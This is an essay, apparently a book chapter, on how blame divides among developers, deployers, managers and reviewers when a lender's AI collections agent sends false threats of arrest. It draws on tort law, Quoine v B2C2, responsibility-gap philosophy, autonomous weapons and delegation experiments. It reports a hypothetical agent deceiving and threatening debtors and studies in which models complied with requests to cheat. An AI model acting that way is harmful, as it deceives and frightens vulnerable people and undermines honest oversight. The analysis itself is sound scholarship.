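American tort law draws a similar line. It can treat someone as intending a harm that they know is substantially certain, but the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* recommends limiting this to harm to a particular victim or to someone in a small group in one area. A railway company can be sure that its trains will injure people over the years without intentionally injuring them.

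These reasons have limits. Helmreich and Pritchard (2021), in *Against the odds*, credit Simons with showing that people with statistical knowledge are not easy to distinguish ethically from those who knowingly harm particular people. One limit arises when a risk falls on only a few people. Suppose that all 20 disclosures occur among 50 customers who live in the same hostel, where the warden opens the post, so each of them has about a 40% chance of exposure. The lender still cannot say which 20 the warden will find out about, but it knows enough to leave these 50 people out of the mailing, so its position is close to that of someone who knows who the victim will be.

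Not knowing who the victims will be is also a poor excuse when the deployer could easily find out. The construction company cannot look up which worker will fall, but the lender's records may well show which customers share an address with someone else, and the agent could check them before writing to each customer.

The argument about size is a defense only for people whose individual acts were justified. If each of the forty small lenders was taking an unreasonable risk with its customers, merging them does not make the risk reasonable. The argument is also no defense for someone who wants the harm, such as the man who poisoned the supermarket jar.

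### Companies too large never to hurt anyone

Helmreich and Pritchard ask how companies and public bodies that will inevitably injure someone can show that they took care not to. They argue that a low probability of harm is poor evidence of care, because a company could keep the probability low and still hope for the harm.

In their example, a bus company called Breakout uses brakes that fail in a rare combination of weather conditions. The danger affects at most one ride in 10,000, and safer brakes would cut profits nearly in half, so the company is not negligent under the Hand formula. But Breakout has also bought a car service, which attracts customers because it has no such failures. Occasional bus crashes are now good for business, and the board hopes for more of them. A second company, Flakeout, has the same buses and no car service. Its researchers think they have found a way to replace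 the brakes at no cost, but the board won't listen to them. Breakout intends the crashes and Flakeout is indifferent to them, yet their passengers face the same risk as the passengers of a company that is doing its best.

One reply is that care just means striking the right balance between harm and cost, whatever the board hopes for. Helmreich and Pritchard answer with the example of a surgeon who takes a pill that makes her more alert but also makes her black out for about two seconds a week. She makes fewer mistakes overall, so her patients as a group are safer, but she is still negligent if she blacks out during an operation and injures the patient. A lender might point out that its agent makes fewer mistakes than its human collectors did, which is a good reason to use the agent but does not excuse leaving a known fault in it.

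Their own view is that care requires what they call the "effortful stance". A person takes this stance if they are disposed to make sure that they either can reasonably expect not to harm anyone or are removing whatever makes that expectation unreasonable. A careful lorry driver will probably injure someone over a long career, but on any given trip he reasonably expects not to, and he brakes if someone steps into the road. A large company cannot intervene in each case, but it can set up a safeguard that would prevent the harm each time unless the safeguard failed.

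Breakout could fit brakes that fail half as often, or a warning system that detects the dangerous weather and brings the bus safely to a stop. Helmreich and Pritchard think only the warning system shows due care, even if both options led to the same number of crashes. With the better brakes, a crash is just something that happens in that weather, but a crash despite the warning system means that something has gone wrong, and people will ask what. Helmreich and Pritchard call their view of risk "modal" because it measures risk by how different the world would have to be for the harm to occur, not by how often the harm occurs.

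The lender faces similar choices. It could buy a better address list, so that fewer letters reach shared homes. Or it could leave the details of the debt out of the letters and put them behind a password, so that a relative who opens a letter learns little. To deal with threats, it could tell the agent again to be polite, which might make threats rarer, or have a separate program hold back any message that mentions arrest. Helmreich and Pritchard would count only the password and the separate program as trying to prevent harm.

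Such measures will sometimes fail too, and the company's duty continues after it installs them. According to Helmreich and Pritchard, once failures occur in a regular and predictable proportion of cases, they are part of how the system works, and the company has to revise the system. If the separate program reliably misses threats that use the word "officers" instead of "police", the lender can no longer treat each miss as a surprise.

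A customer whose relative has read about her debts, however, may not care whether the lender was blocking disclosures or making them rarer. Most customers would prefer the better address list to the password if the list would protect more people. Helmreich and Pritchard accept that blocking may sometimes leave more people injured than lowering the odds would, and they do not claim that blocking is right in those cases. An assessor can still use their distinction as evidence of the lender's attitude, as long as the assessor also gives weight to the number of people harmed.

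### When to measure what the deployer knew

The manager wrote her instruction before any of the messages existed, so it matters whether an assessor looks at her state of mind when she wrote it or later. The Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide this question of timing in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a case about two trading programs.

B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange with a program that Boonen, one of B2C2's directors, had mostly designed. The program needed prices to work from even when hardly anyone else was offering to trade, so Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for selling one Ethereum (ETH). The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

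In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which normally made most of the offers on the platform. The program lost access to prices on other exchanges. On 19 April, the platform's software flagged two customers who had borrowed ETH as possibly unable to repay it, and automatically bought ETH for them at the best price available. In 13 trades, B2C2's program sold them about 309 ETH for about 3,093 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and cancelled the trades.

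B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it. But no human at B2C2 knew of the trades as they happened. Four of the five judges ruled for B2C2 on the contracts (Fountain Court Chambers, *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal*, 2020).

The majority held that the programmers' knowledge was what counted. Both programs were deterministic: they always gave the same output for the same input and could do only what someone had programmed them to do. The judges therefore worked back from what B2C2's program did to what Boonen had in mind. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a buyer making a mistake would ever accept the price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake. They found no such knowledge and no attempt to take advantage.

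Critics objected that no programmer can know about a mistake that someone else will make months later. The majority replied that the law is concerned with the type of mistake, so Boonen did not have to foresee the details of these trades. The court in *Bainbridge* likewise required knowledge only of the type of crime.

According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the trial court had considered the programmer's state of mind only as it was when he wrote the software. The appeal judges also considered his state of mind from then until each contract was made. Otherwise, someone who learned of a mistake after writing a program could leave it running to exploit the mistake and still claim not to have known.

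However, they refused to ask what the two sides would have agreed to if they had met on a trading floor just before the trades. The parties had chosen to trade without a last look at the terms. Asking what the lender would have said can help an assessor interpret its instruction. But the fact that the manager would have known something if she had read a message is not evidence that she knew it.

*Quoine* is a contract case and applies to the lender only by analogy. Unlike Boonen's program, the lender's agent is built on a language model, so it may write different messages to two customers with identical records, and nobody programmed any of the sentences. The state of mind of whoever built the model would therefore reveal little about message A. But the judges also mentioned the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm", and this part of the ruling fits the lender well, because its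 managers can learn what the agent is doing and switch it off.

### How the same instruction becomes worse

Suppose that the lender never changes its instruction, and that the following happens over six weeks:

| Date | Event | State of mind about further false threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | The manager gives the instruction without testing the agent | Negligence, if a reasonable lender would have tested it |
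| 9 June | The agent sends message A | Negligence |
| 12 June | The customer complains, but nobody opens her email | Negligence, now with a warning that the lender should have read |
| 22 June | The head of collections reads the complaint, finds the threat in the log and leaves the agent running | Recklessness, unless she is investigating quickly |
| 6 July | Staff read 2,000 messages and find four false threats | Knowledge that more will follow if nothing changes |
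| 13 July | She turns down a free filter because collections are rising | Knowledge, with evidence of purpose |

Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard* reproduces an 1837 case that parallels the change on 22 June. A man built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages, and people warned him repeatedly over five weeks that it might catch fire. His stock was insured, and he said "he would chance it". He cut a chimney through the hay as a precaution, but the stack burst into flames and the fire destroyed the cottages. The judges treated this as negligence. Under the modern definitions, a man who understood the warnings and took the chance anyway looks reckless, although the chimney suggests that he was not wholly indifferent.

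One complaint need not make the head of collections reckless straight away. She may reasonably want a day or two to find out whether the threat was real and how it happened. But the agent sends more than 1,300 messages a day, so she has much less time than she would with a human collector. At the rate her staff later find, a week's delay would mean about 19 more threats.

By 6 July, 2,000 messages have included four threats, which suggests about 80 a month. Even if the true rate is a quarter of that, the agent will make 20 a month, so she can be practically certain of more. Her knowledge is statistical, since she doesn't know which customers the agent will threaten. But Simons's reasons for leniency don't help her much, because false threats of arrest are not an unavoidable side effect of a useful activity, and she could pause the agent while someone repairs it.

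Under English law, someone who accidentally creates a danger can be guilty of a crime if they realise what is happening and do nothing about it. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep holding a lit cigarette and woke to find his mattress smouldering. He moved to another room and went back to sleep, and the house caught fire. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had done nothing about the fire he started. The same reasoning answers the objection she might raise, that she did nothing after 22 June and the agent sent the threats, since the lender set its agent to work and can stop it.

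What the head of collections learns in July does not change what anyone knew on 9 June, so the lender was at most negligent about the first threat. If the agent sends another customer an identical threat on 14 July, the lender will have let it go out knowing that the agent would send threats like it.

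## Does the AI's choice relieve the humans, and which humans answer?

The lender could admit everything it knew in July and still point out that the agent picked the customer and wrote the threat. If the agent's choice relieves the lender of blame, and the agent cannot take blame either, then nobody is to blame for making a woman so afraid of the police that she paid. Philosophers have argued about such responsibility gaps for more than twenty years, mostly in discussions of weapons.

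### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the ordinary rule for machines. The manufacturer tells the operator what the machine will do, and an operator who runs it as described controls it and answers for the results. If the machine does something the manual excludes, the manufacturer answers. A machine that keeps learning while people use it doesn't fit this rule. In one example, a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors to improve, and nobody could have predicted or prevented this one. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for it.

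Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome, and not because of a fault in its orders or aim. Sparrow rules out each candidate for responsibility. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and a system that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. The commanding officer's order influenced the choice but did not determine it. The machine can be responsible only if people could punish it, and Sparrow thinks they could do that only if it could suffer in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent.

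Together, the two papers give an argument with four premises:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they controlled it.
2. Nobody who builds, deploys or uses a learning machine controls the particular acts it chooses.
3. The machine cannot be responsible.
4. There is no other candidate.

If all four are true, nobody is responsible. Sparrow adds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so using such weapons would be wrong. Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and will have to change how it assigns responsibility.

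Both philosophers concede points that narrow the gap. Matthias allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. Sparrow accepts that if "autonomous" means only that a weapon sometimes kills people nobody meant to kill, the officer who uses it is responsible for the deaths, as with long-range artillery. He thinks the gap arises with machines that have ends of their own but are not full moral agents. He compares them to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too young to be responsible for what they do.

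That comparison can also be used against him. People condemn commanders who send children into battle partly because nobody can control what the children will do. In 2012, the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of enlisting children and using them to fight, but not of everything the children did. A person can likewise answer for sending out an AI without answering for each of its acts.

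### Control over a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts that responsibility requires control but argues that the commander has some. On his strict definition, a commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would occur if she gave a certain order and would not occur if she didn't. Suppose she sends an autonomous weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. She controls whether there is a weapon in the region that might attack something, but not whether it attacks one particular vehicle, because in a similar situation it might attack another vehicle or none.

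Himmelreich argues that this is enough control to make the commander responsible. He imagines a killer who has two victims at his mercy and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer does not control which victim dies, but nobody would excuse him. Because the killer wants a death and the commander does not want a war crime, Himmelreich adds a second example. A mountain rescue leader sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that the attempt is dangerous, and the climber and a ranger die. The leader has to account for taking that risk, even if she deserves no blame for it.

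The commander is then responsible for less than Sparrow was asking about. "The weapon attacks something or nothing" includes every mission in which all goes well, so a commander who controls that outcome controls little more than whether to take the risk. Himmelreich accepts this and concludes that the commander is responsible for taking the risk, not for the bombing itself.

This is still useful to an assessor, because the lender also chose a risk, and its blame depends partly on what it knew about that risk. Matthias dismissed statistics as an answer because knowing that 97% of lifts perform well does not guarantee that a particular lift will. But the head of collections could decide whether 80 false threats a month were acceptable without a guarantee about any one customer.

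Other philosophers reject the premise about control. On a tracing theory, people can be responsible for something they could no longer control if it resulted from something they did control. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he could have decided not to drink. On this view, the head of collections is responsible for the threat of 14 July itself, because she could have accepted the free filter the day before.

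### Fault before the act

The gap argument is about whether one person controlled the killing, which makes it easy to overlook people who did something wrong earlier. *Can we Bridge AI’s responsibility gap at Will?* (Kiener, 2022) describes Schulzke's 2013 argument that commanders deserve blame if they send an autonomous weapon into combat with inadequate rules of engagement or fail to ensure it is safe to use. Commanders control those conditions even if they do not control the weapon's choices.

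Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, supports this reply with a case in which a human chose to kill. Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq, raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl with the help of other soldiers and killed her parents and her six-year-old sister. Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and the army had kept him on duty. Schieman argues that Green's superiors deserve blame for this, and that their blame is more or less independent of his. If a soldier's wicked choice does not relieve his commanders of blame, it is hard to see why a machine's choice should.

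Someone who believes in the gap can answer that this accounts only for the commanders' share of the blame. Green also deserved blame for the murders themselves, and when a machine kills, nobody seems to take on that blame. This is true, but it may not be a problem, because a shortage of blame is troubling only if somebody has escaped what they deserve. If a human collector had typed message A, he would deserve blame for lying to a frightened woman. When the agent writes the message, perhaps no person has told that lie, so there is less blame in total.

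Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks but not duties, which leads to a similar conclusion about delegation. On this view, a lender that gives its agent the task of writing to customers keeps its own duty not to deceive them.

### Answering without blame

Kiener assumes that some responsibility gaps are real and asks whether people can close them by declaring themselves responsible. Champagne and Tonkens proposed that senior officers accept "blank check" responsibility, including blame and punishment, for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Kiener objects that blame requires fault. If the officer did nothing wrong, her declaration cannot make her blameworthy, and if she did something wrong, she deserves blame even without the declaration.

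Kiener thinks people can take on answerability, meaning an obligation to explain the harm and often to apologise or prevent a repetition. He compares this to promising, which creates obligations because it is valuable for people to be able to bind themselves to one another. An injured person has a similar interest in somebody *owing* her an explanation. The person who takes this on must have been involved in developing or using the system, since an apology from a stranger would mean little. After message A, the head of collections could write to the customer and make herself answerable. Kiener does not dispute any of the four premises as they apply to blame, and if nobody volunteers to be answerable, the customer gets no explanation.

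*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of controlling agents that act too often for anyone to check each act. Before the agent starts, a person sets a "normative agenda", which lists the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it must weigh and the events that require it to stop and ask. Afterwards, the person inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. In the paper's example, an agent handles correspondence for the head of a research group. Each meeting it declines may look unimportant, but together the refusals cut a student off from supervision, which someone inspecting them one at a time could easily miss.

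Baum and colleagues argue that the head of the group owes the student an answer even if she set a careful agenda and could not have foreseen the pattern. The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. Baum and colleagues reply that she had this opportunity earlier, when she could take precautions against harms of that type. They therefore hold that a person can be answerable for a particular act without having had control over it, though they still require fault for blame.

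The account also helps to separate the parties' responsibilities. If the agenda was careless or nobody inspected the results, the person who set it is at fault. If the agenda was sound but the system failed to follow it, the system's provider has to answer. Both may have to answer fully for the same harm, because one party's explanation does not reduce the other's obligation. The lender's agenda does badly by this standard because it was a single sentence, with no instruction about when to stop and no plan for inspection. But as Baum and colleagues concede, a company could produce long agendas and inspection records just for show. Their account also does not settle who must compensate the customer.

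### Weapons that choose their targets

Autonomous weapons are the most developed case of class authorization. A commander approves attacks on a kind of object within a set area and time, and the weapon selects the particular objects. The conditions that trigger a strike are called the weapon's target profile. An anti-tank weapon, for example, might strike any object whose radar outline, sound and ground vibrations all match a tank's.

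In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) argues that limits set beforehand can keep such a weapon under meaningful human control even when nobody can call it back. Suppose the anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. She can require several sensors to agree before it fires. She can also choose a weapon that physically can't do much else, such as one with a range of five miles, which can't reach a city fifty miles away. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and argues that humans need to be in the policy loop.

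Wood argues that someone does control the machine, but sets a low standard for control. According to Wood, a person who fires a gun blindly into the air still controls it, and uses that control with gross negligence. Such control is enough to make the shooter responsible, but it does not justify the shot. Wood also assumes that commanders understand their weapon and act in good faith, and excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, the kind that worried Matthias.

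Message C is like a strike on a bulldozer that looks like a tank. The man's account matched the profile "overdue", and the lender could have reduced such errors by checking the records first. Wood's argument applies less well to message A. Once an anti-tank weapon has picked a target, it can only fire, whereas the lender's agent can write anything. The lender limited whom the agent could contact but hardly limited what it could say.

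In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, Gaeta (2024) argues that the user of an autonomous weapon always performs the attack, even when a failure makes the weapon strike people the user did not mean to harm. Criminal guilt requires an act as well as a state of mind, and most of the debate has been about the state of mind. If Gaeta is right, a commander cannot claim that the weapon performed the attack, but she can still argue that she lacked the state of mind the crime requires. Programmers are harder to convict of a war crime because they usually do their work in peacetime, with no connection to a particular conflict.

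In *Prosecutor v. Blaškić* (2004), the appeals judges of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a person who orders an act can be guilty of ordering a crime that someone else commits in carrying it out, if the person giving the order was aware of a substantial likelihood of that crime. The trial judges had required only that the person know of a risk and accept it. The appeals judges considered this too strict on commanders, because nearly every military order carries some risk of a crime.

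Under a similar standard, the manager's instruction on 1 June would not count as ordering false threats, since nothing suggests she knew they were likely. If the head of collections had reissued the instruction on 13 July, when she knew more threats would follow, that probably would have counted as ordering them.

Commanders can also be guilty without giving an order. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, they answer for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The head of collections was in a similar position after she read the complaint on 22 June. But both rules apply to commanders of people who commit crimes, and a weapon or an AI collections agent cannot commit one. An assessor can use these rules' standards of knowledge, but cannot simply convict the deployer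 under them.

### A free choice or an innocent agent

In law, a free human choice that comes between one person's conduct and the harm usually breaks the chain of causation. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the dead man was an informed adult who had freely chosen to inject the drug.

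An innocent agent, by contrast, does not break the chain of causation. In *R v Michael* (1840), a woman who wanted to kill her baby gave its nurse a bottle of laudanum, a poisonous preparation of opium, and told her it was medicine. The nurse decided not to use it and left it on the mantelpiece. The nurse's five-year-old son found the bottle and gave some to the baby, who died. The mother was guilty of murder, as if she had given the poison herself, although she had not planned for the boy to do it.

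An AI agent resembles the boy more than the man with the syringe. A choice breaks the chain of causation because the law treats the person who made it as answerable for it. An AI may know far more about debt law than the manager does, but knowledge alone does not make it answerable.

Innocent agency may still help the customer less than she hopes. It only prevents the lender from arguing that the agent's choice broke the causal link between the lender and the harm, so any carelessness by the lender in June or recklessness in July still counts as a cause of the threats. It does not make the manager guilty of anything, because she lacked the guilty mind that the mother in *Michael* had.

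Courts may also decline to hold someone responsible for a harm that came about through an event nobody could have expected, such as lightning striking the ambulance taking the man they injured to hospital. A false threat in debt collection is not that unexpected.

This could change if AI systems became responsible agents. Sparrow thinks they would have to be "moral persons", to whom people also owed something, and he doubts they ever will be. If they were, the agent that wrote message A would be more like the man with the syringe. Its free choice might break the chain of causation, and a lender that had taken proper care would have a much better defence against blame. The rules on accessories, which now apply only by analogy, could apply directly, because the lender would be assisting someone capable of committing a crime.

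But a careless lender would still risk being held liable. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), young offenders on a training exercise escaped at night while the officers in charge were in bed, and damaged a yacht. The boys had chosen to do it, but the House of Lords held that the officers could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care, because they were supposed to control the boys and could easily foresee what an escape might lead to. So if the AI were itself responsible, the customer could blame it too, but that alone would not excuse people who had a duty to supervise it.

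### Hilbert's layers

Even when the AI's choice relieves none of the humans, an assessor still has to divide responsibility among them. Hilbert's *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (*PNAS*, 2026) does this by following a machine-learning system from design to use. At each of five layers, people make deliberate choices that shape what the system produces.

| Layer | What people decide | Who decides in the lender's case |
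|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective function | What goal the training pursues | The developer |
| 1. Training and alignment | Which data and feedback shape the model | The developer |
| 2. Deployment | Where to use the system, with what instructions and safeguards | The lender |
| 3. User interaction | What to ask for | The collections manager |
| 4. Duty of care | How to watch for harm and correct it | The manager and the head of collections |

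Hilbert grades each person's responsibility by how specifically they intended the output and how far they could foresee that kind of harm. In his example, a manufacturer whose die always lands on the same face knows exactly what each roll will produce, while the maker of a fair die has chosen only the probabilities but is still responsible for them. If rolling the same number five times in a row would cause damage, the maker of the fair die knows that this will happen about once in every 1,300 sets of five rolls. A clear warning may shift responsibility to people who keep rolling. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides, and its developer shaped the probabilities without choosing any particular sentence.

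For message A, this means asking whether the developer knew that its model sometimes makes false threats under pressure to get results, and whether it warned the lender. If the developer warned clearly and the lender added no safeguard, the lender bears most of the responsibility. If the developer hid the problem, the developer bears much more of it. Hilbert recognises that a customer can hardly prove what went wrong inside a model with billions of parameters. He suggests that when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, courts should presume the system was defective and let the company show that it took adequate care.

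The layers work less well for message C. The false entry in the lender's records may have come from a clerk who had nothing to do with AI, and she doesn't clearly belong in any of the five layers. An assessor who uses Hilbert's scheme should add whoever supplied the information the agent acted on.

### Intention or only involvement?

Hilbert claims that the chain of human intention from objective to output is "unbroken by design". It would break only if a system replaced its goals with new ones that nobody could trace to any human input, and he says no existing system can do this. But he concedes that hardly anyone intends the harmful output.

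These statements are compatible only if a chain of intention can lead to a harm that nobody in it intended. Each person in the chain acted intentionally. An engineer at the developer trained a model to predict text, a manager at the lender bought an agent, and another manager typed an instruction. But their reasons, unlike those of Anscombe's man at the pump, do not form one series of answers to the question "Why?" If someone asked the engineer why she was training the model, she would not answer, "To threaten a woman with arrest." Tracing the choices back from message A therefore shows who was involved, but not that any of them intended the threat.

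One could use the same method to trace an unbroken chain of intentional acts behind almost any accident. If a passenger breaks an ankle on a railway platform, someone intentionally built the railway, someone intentionally drove the train, and the passenger intentionally bought a ticket.

Hilbert quotes Anscombe's remark that it is "nonsense to pretend" that people do not intend the means they take to their ends. That is a good reply to someone who chose the means, but the agent chose to threaten the customer, and threats were not part of the manager's plan. Hilbert also says that a person's responsibility deepens when a system behaves unexpectedly in pursuit of a goal that person gave it. That is true if the person could have foreseen such behaviour. If they could not have foreseen it, they are not more blameworthy merely because it served their goal.

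Hilbert's grading is more convincing than his claim about the chain because it depends largely on foreseeability. He says liability requires only that deliberate decisions made a *category* of output a foreseeable risk. That describes recklessness and negligence, and an assessor can accept it without finding that anyone intended harm. The layers are then a good checklist of people to investigate. They also make it hard for anyone involved to blame the machine, since people chose its goal and safeguards, and someone could have switched it off.

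### The person who clicked "yes"

Suppose that after the first complaints the lender hires a clerk to approve every message. She works 160 hours a month, which gives her about 14 seconds for each of the 40,000 messages. She approves another false threat, and the log records her name, the time and the word "approved". There is no equally clear record of the decisions to hire only one clerk and not to install a filter.

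An investigation might stop with the clerk because she was the last human to act, saw the threat, and could have refused it. Hilbert's grading could make this worse. By specificity alone, the clerk would bear the most responsibility, because she approved this exact message, whereas the manager approved only a kind of message. Hilbert says that specific intentions often go together with control over the system, but the clerk had little control. She did not set the pace or write the instruction, and she could not change the agent.

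Sparrow thought it unfair to hold officers entirely responsible for what they could not control, and the same applies to people lower in the hierarchy. Wood warns that people who approve an AI's recommendations may defer to it, and calls systems that encourage this "will-offloading". People who defer in this way are formally in charge of each act but, in Wood's view, no longer meaningfully control anything. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, testers caught far fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which suggests that this can happen quickly.

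The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame and protects the company and its technology, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

The death of Elaine Herzberg shows how this can happen even when the operator is at fault. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed her as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had previously put two people in each car, but Rafaela Vasquez was supervising this one alone, and she was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that her inattention was the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for assessing the risks badly, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded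 guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez deserved blame for looking at her phone, but not for Uber's decision to leave one person alone in the car. An assessor can separate the clerk's blame from the lender's in the same way, by asking what she could see, how long she had, and what would have happened to her if she had refused more messages or worked more slowly. She deserves some blame if she ignored an obvious threat that she had time to read. But if the lender gave her 14 seconds a message and reprimanded her whenever she fell behind, most of the blame for her mistake belongs to whoever set that pace. Making her sign a statement that she "accepts responsibility for all approved messages" would not change this because, as Kiener argues, nobody can become blameworthy just by agreeing to be blamed.

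## How vague instructions change what people ask for and whom they blame

The collections manager wrote one sentence and left the agent to work out the rest. Most people write short instructions to save time, but a vague instruction can also let someone get an agent to do something wrong without asking for it. Researchers have measured how often people take advantage of this and whether observers blame them less when they do.

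### Cheating by rule, by example and by dial

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on cheating through a helper or a machine. Most used a standard test of honesty in which a participant watches ten rolls of a die on a screen and reports the results. The participant earns one cent for each point reported, whatever the die showed, so reporting ten sixes earns 60 cents.

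The first study had 597 participants. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the others had a machine do it. Of those using a machine, some wrote a rule for each result, such as reporting a one as a six. Others trained the machine by choosing a set of example reports, which could be honest, sometimes inflated or always six. The rest set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The second study had 801 participants, and anyone offered a machine could still report the rolls themselves. About half did, and the table leaves them out.

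| How people reported | Participants (first and second study) | Honest in both studies | 95% confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 152 and 205 | about 95% | 90–98% and 93–99% |
| Wrote rules | 142 and 104 | about 75% | 67–81% and 67–84% |
| Chose example reports | 150 and 103 | about 50% | 43–60% and 37–58% |
| Set the dial | 153 and 99 | about 15% | 8–19% and 10–25% |

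The figure for the dial looks worse than it is, because only one of the seven positions counted as honest. People who turned the dial at random would have been "honest" 14% of the time, but they would also have chosen full profit only 14% of the time. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the dishonest participants cheated as much as they could, which is more than a quarter of everyone who used the dial.

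Köbis and colleagues explain the differences by people's discomfort at seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lying to the machine instead of having to spell it out in rules. Chakroff, Thomas and colleagues (2015) similarly cite findings that people behave worse when the wrong is less obvious, for example when they can steal tokens worth $10 instead of cash. But when Köbis and colleagues asked participants about feelings such as guilt, they found no clear pattern. Vagueness also can't be the whole explanation, because honesty fell by 20 percentage points even among people who wrote exact rules.

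The lender's manager typed a sentence, and people who typed sentences cheated much less than people who used the dial. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in their own words, one for a human helper and one for an AI chatbot. The writers said about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same as with exact rules, and they did not ask for significantly more cheating from the chatbot than from the human. Independent readers thought 40% were dishonest. Either some writers understated what they wanted or some readers saw dishonesty that was not there, so an assessor should not rely entirely on either group's interpretation of a vague sentence.

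The dial is closer to a product setting. Suppose the lender's software had a slider from "protect customer relationships" to "maximise recovery". A manager who would never type "tell her the police are coming" might push the slider all the way to recovery, approving a class of messages without describing any of them or thinking about what the agent would write.

### Human helpers refused more often

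A dishonest request does no harm until someone carries it out, whether or not it is vague. Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions to OpenAI's model GPT-4 and to 975 people, who earned a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. When the writer wanted as much cheating as possible, people complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 complied 93% of the time.

Köbis and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a tax game, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and 35% of whatever income they declared went to the Red Cross. When asked to declare nothing, human helpers complied 26% of the time and the machine 61%. Humans and the machine each declared the full income in 35% of cases, but humans declared part of it in another 39%, compared with 4% for the machine. Many of the humans therefore cheated, but less than they were asked to.

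Prohibitions helped, but their effect depended on how specific they were and where they appeared. The researchers tested three kinds of message on four models, placing each either in the system's standing instructions or after the user's own words. In the die game, a general reminder about honesty mostly stopped GPT-4 from cheating, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 mostly kept cheating. Those three changed their usual response only when an explicit ban on misreporting came after the user's words. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that someone who wants a machine to cheat is unlikely to add such a ban.

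These results have limits. People could gain at most 60 cents in the die game, and the honest answer was always clear, whereas a debt collector often has to judge how firmly to write. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their rates of compliance are weak evidence of how a lender's agent would behave in late 2026. Delegation also does not always make people behave worse. Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, found more cooperation when artificial agents played for people in a game about avoiding a shared loss.

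### When vagueness is evidence of intention

In the die game, the rolls were fixed, so the only way to earn more than an honest player was to lie. A participant who understood this and set the dial to "maximize profit" was asking for lies, even though the label did not mention them. A lender can recover more money honestly, for example by writing to borrowers at better times or offering smaller instalments, so a slider set to "maximise recovery" is much weaker evidence that the manager wanted threats.

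Participants took advantage of a vague method when they had one, but the experiments give little reason to think that people seek out vagueness in order to cheat. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate when they could use the dial or the example reports, but about half delegated whichever method was available.

A vague instruction is also weak evidence because innocent people write so many of them. Suppose that 10 managers in 100 want their agents to threaten customers. All 10 write vague instructions, but so do 60 of the other 90. Only 10 of the 70 vague instructions, or 14%, come from managers who want threats, which is only slightly more than the 10% an assessor would have guessed without seeing the instruction. Now suppose that every manager starts with a template that forbids threats, and that 8 of the 10 delete this line but only 2 of the other 90 do. A manager who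 deleted it has an 80% chance of wanting threats. An assessor should therefore look for conduct that an innocent manager would be unlikely to share.

One example is an instruction that is vague about only one thing. If a manager specifies the greeting, the size of the instalments and the hours for sending messages, but writes only "be persuasive" about the consequences of not paying, she was evidently not trying to save time. Her choice of agent can also be revealing. In a supplementary experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people who could see how agents had reported earlier die rolls preferred the dishonest ones. A manager who tries three agents and picks the one that threatens people, because it collects the most, doesn't need to mention threats in her instruction.

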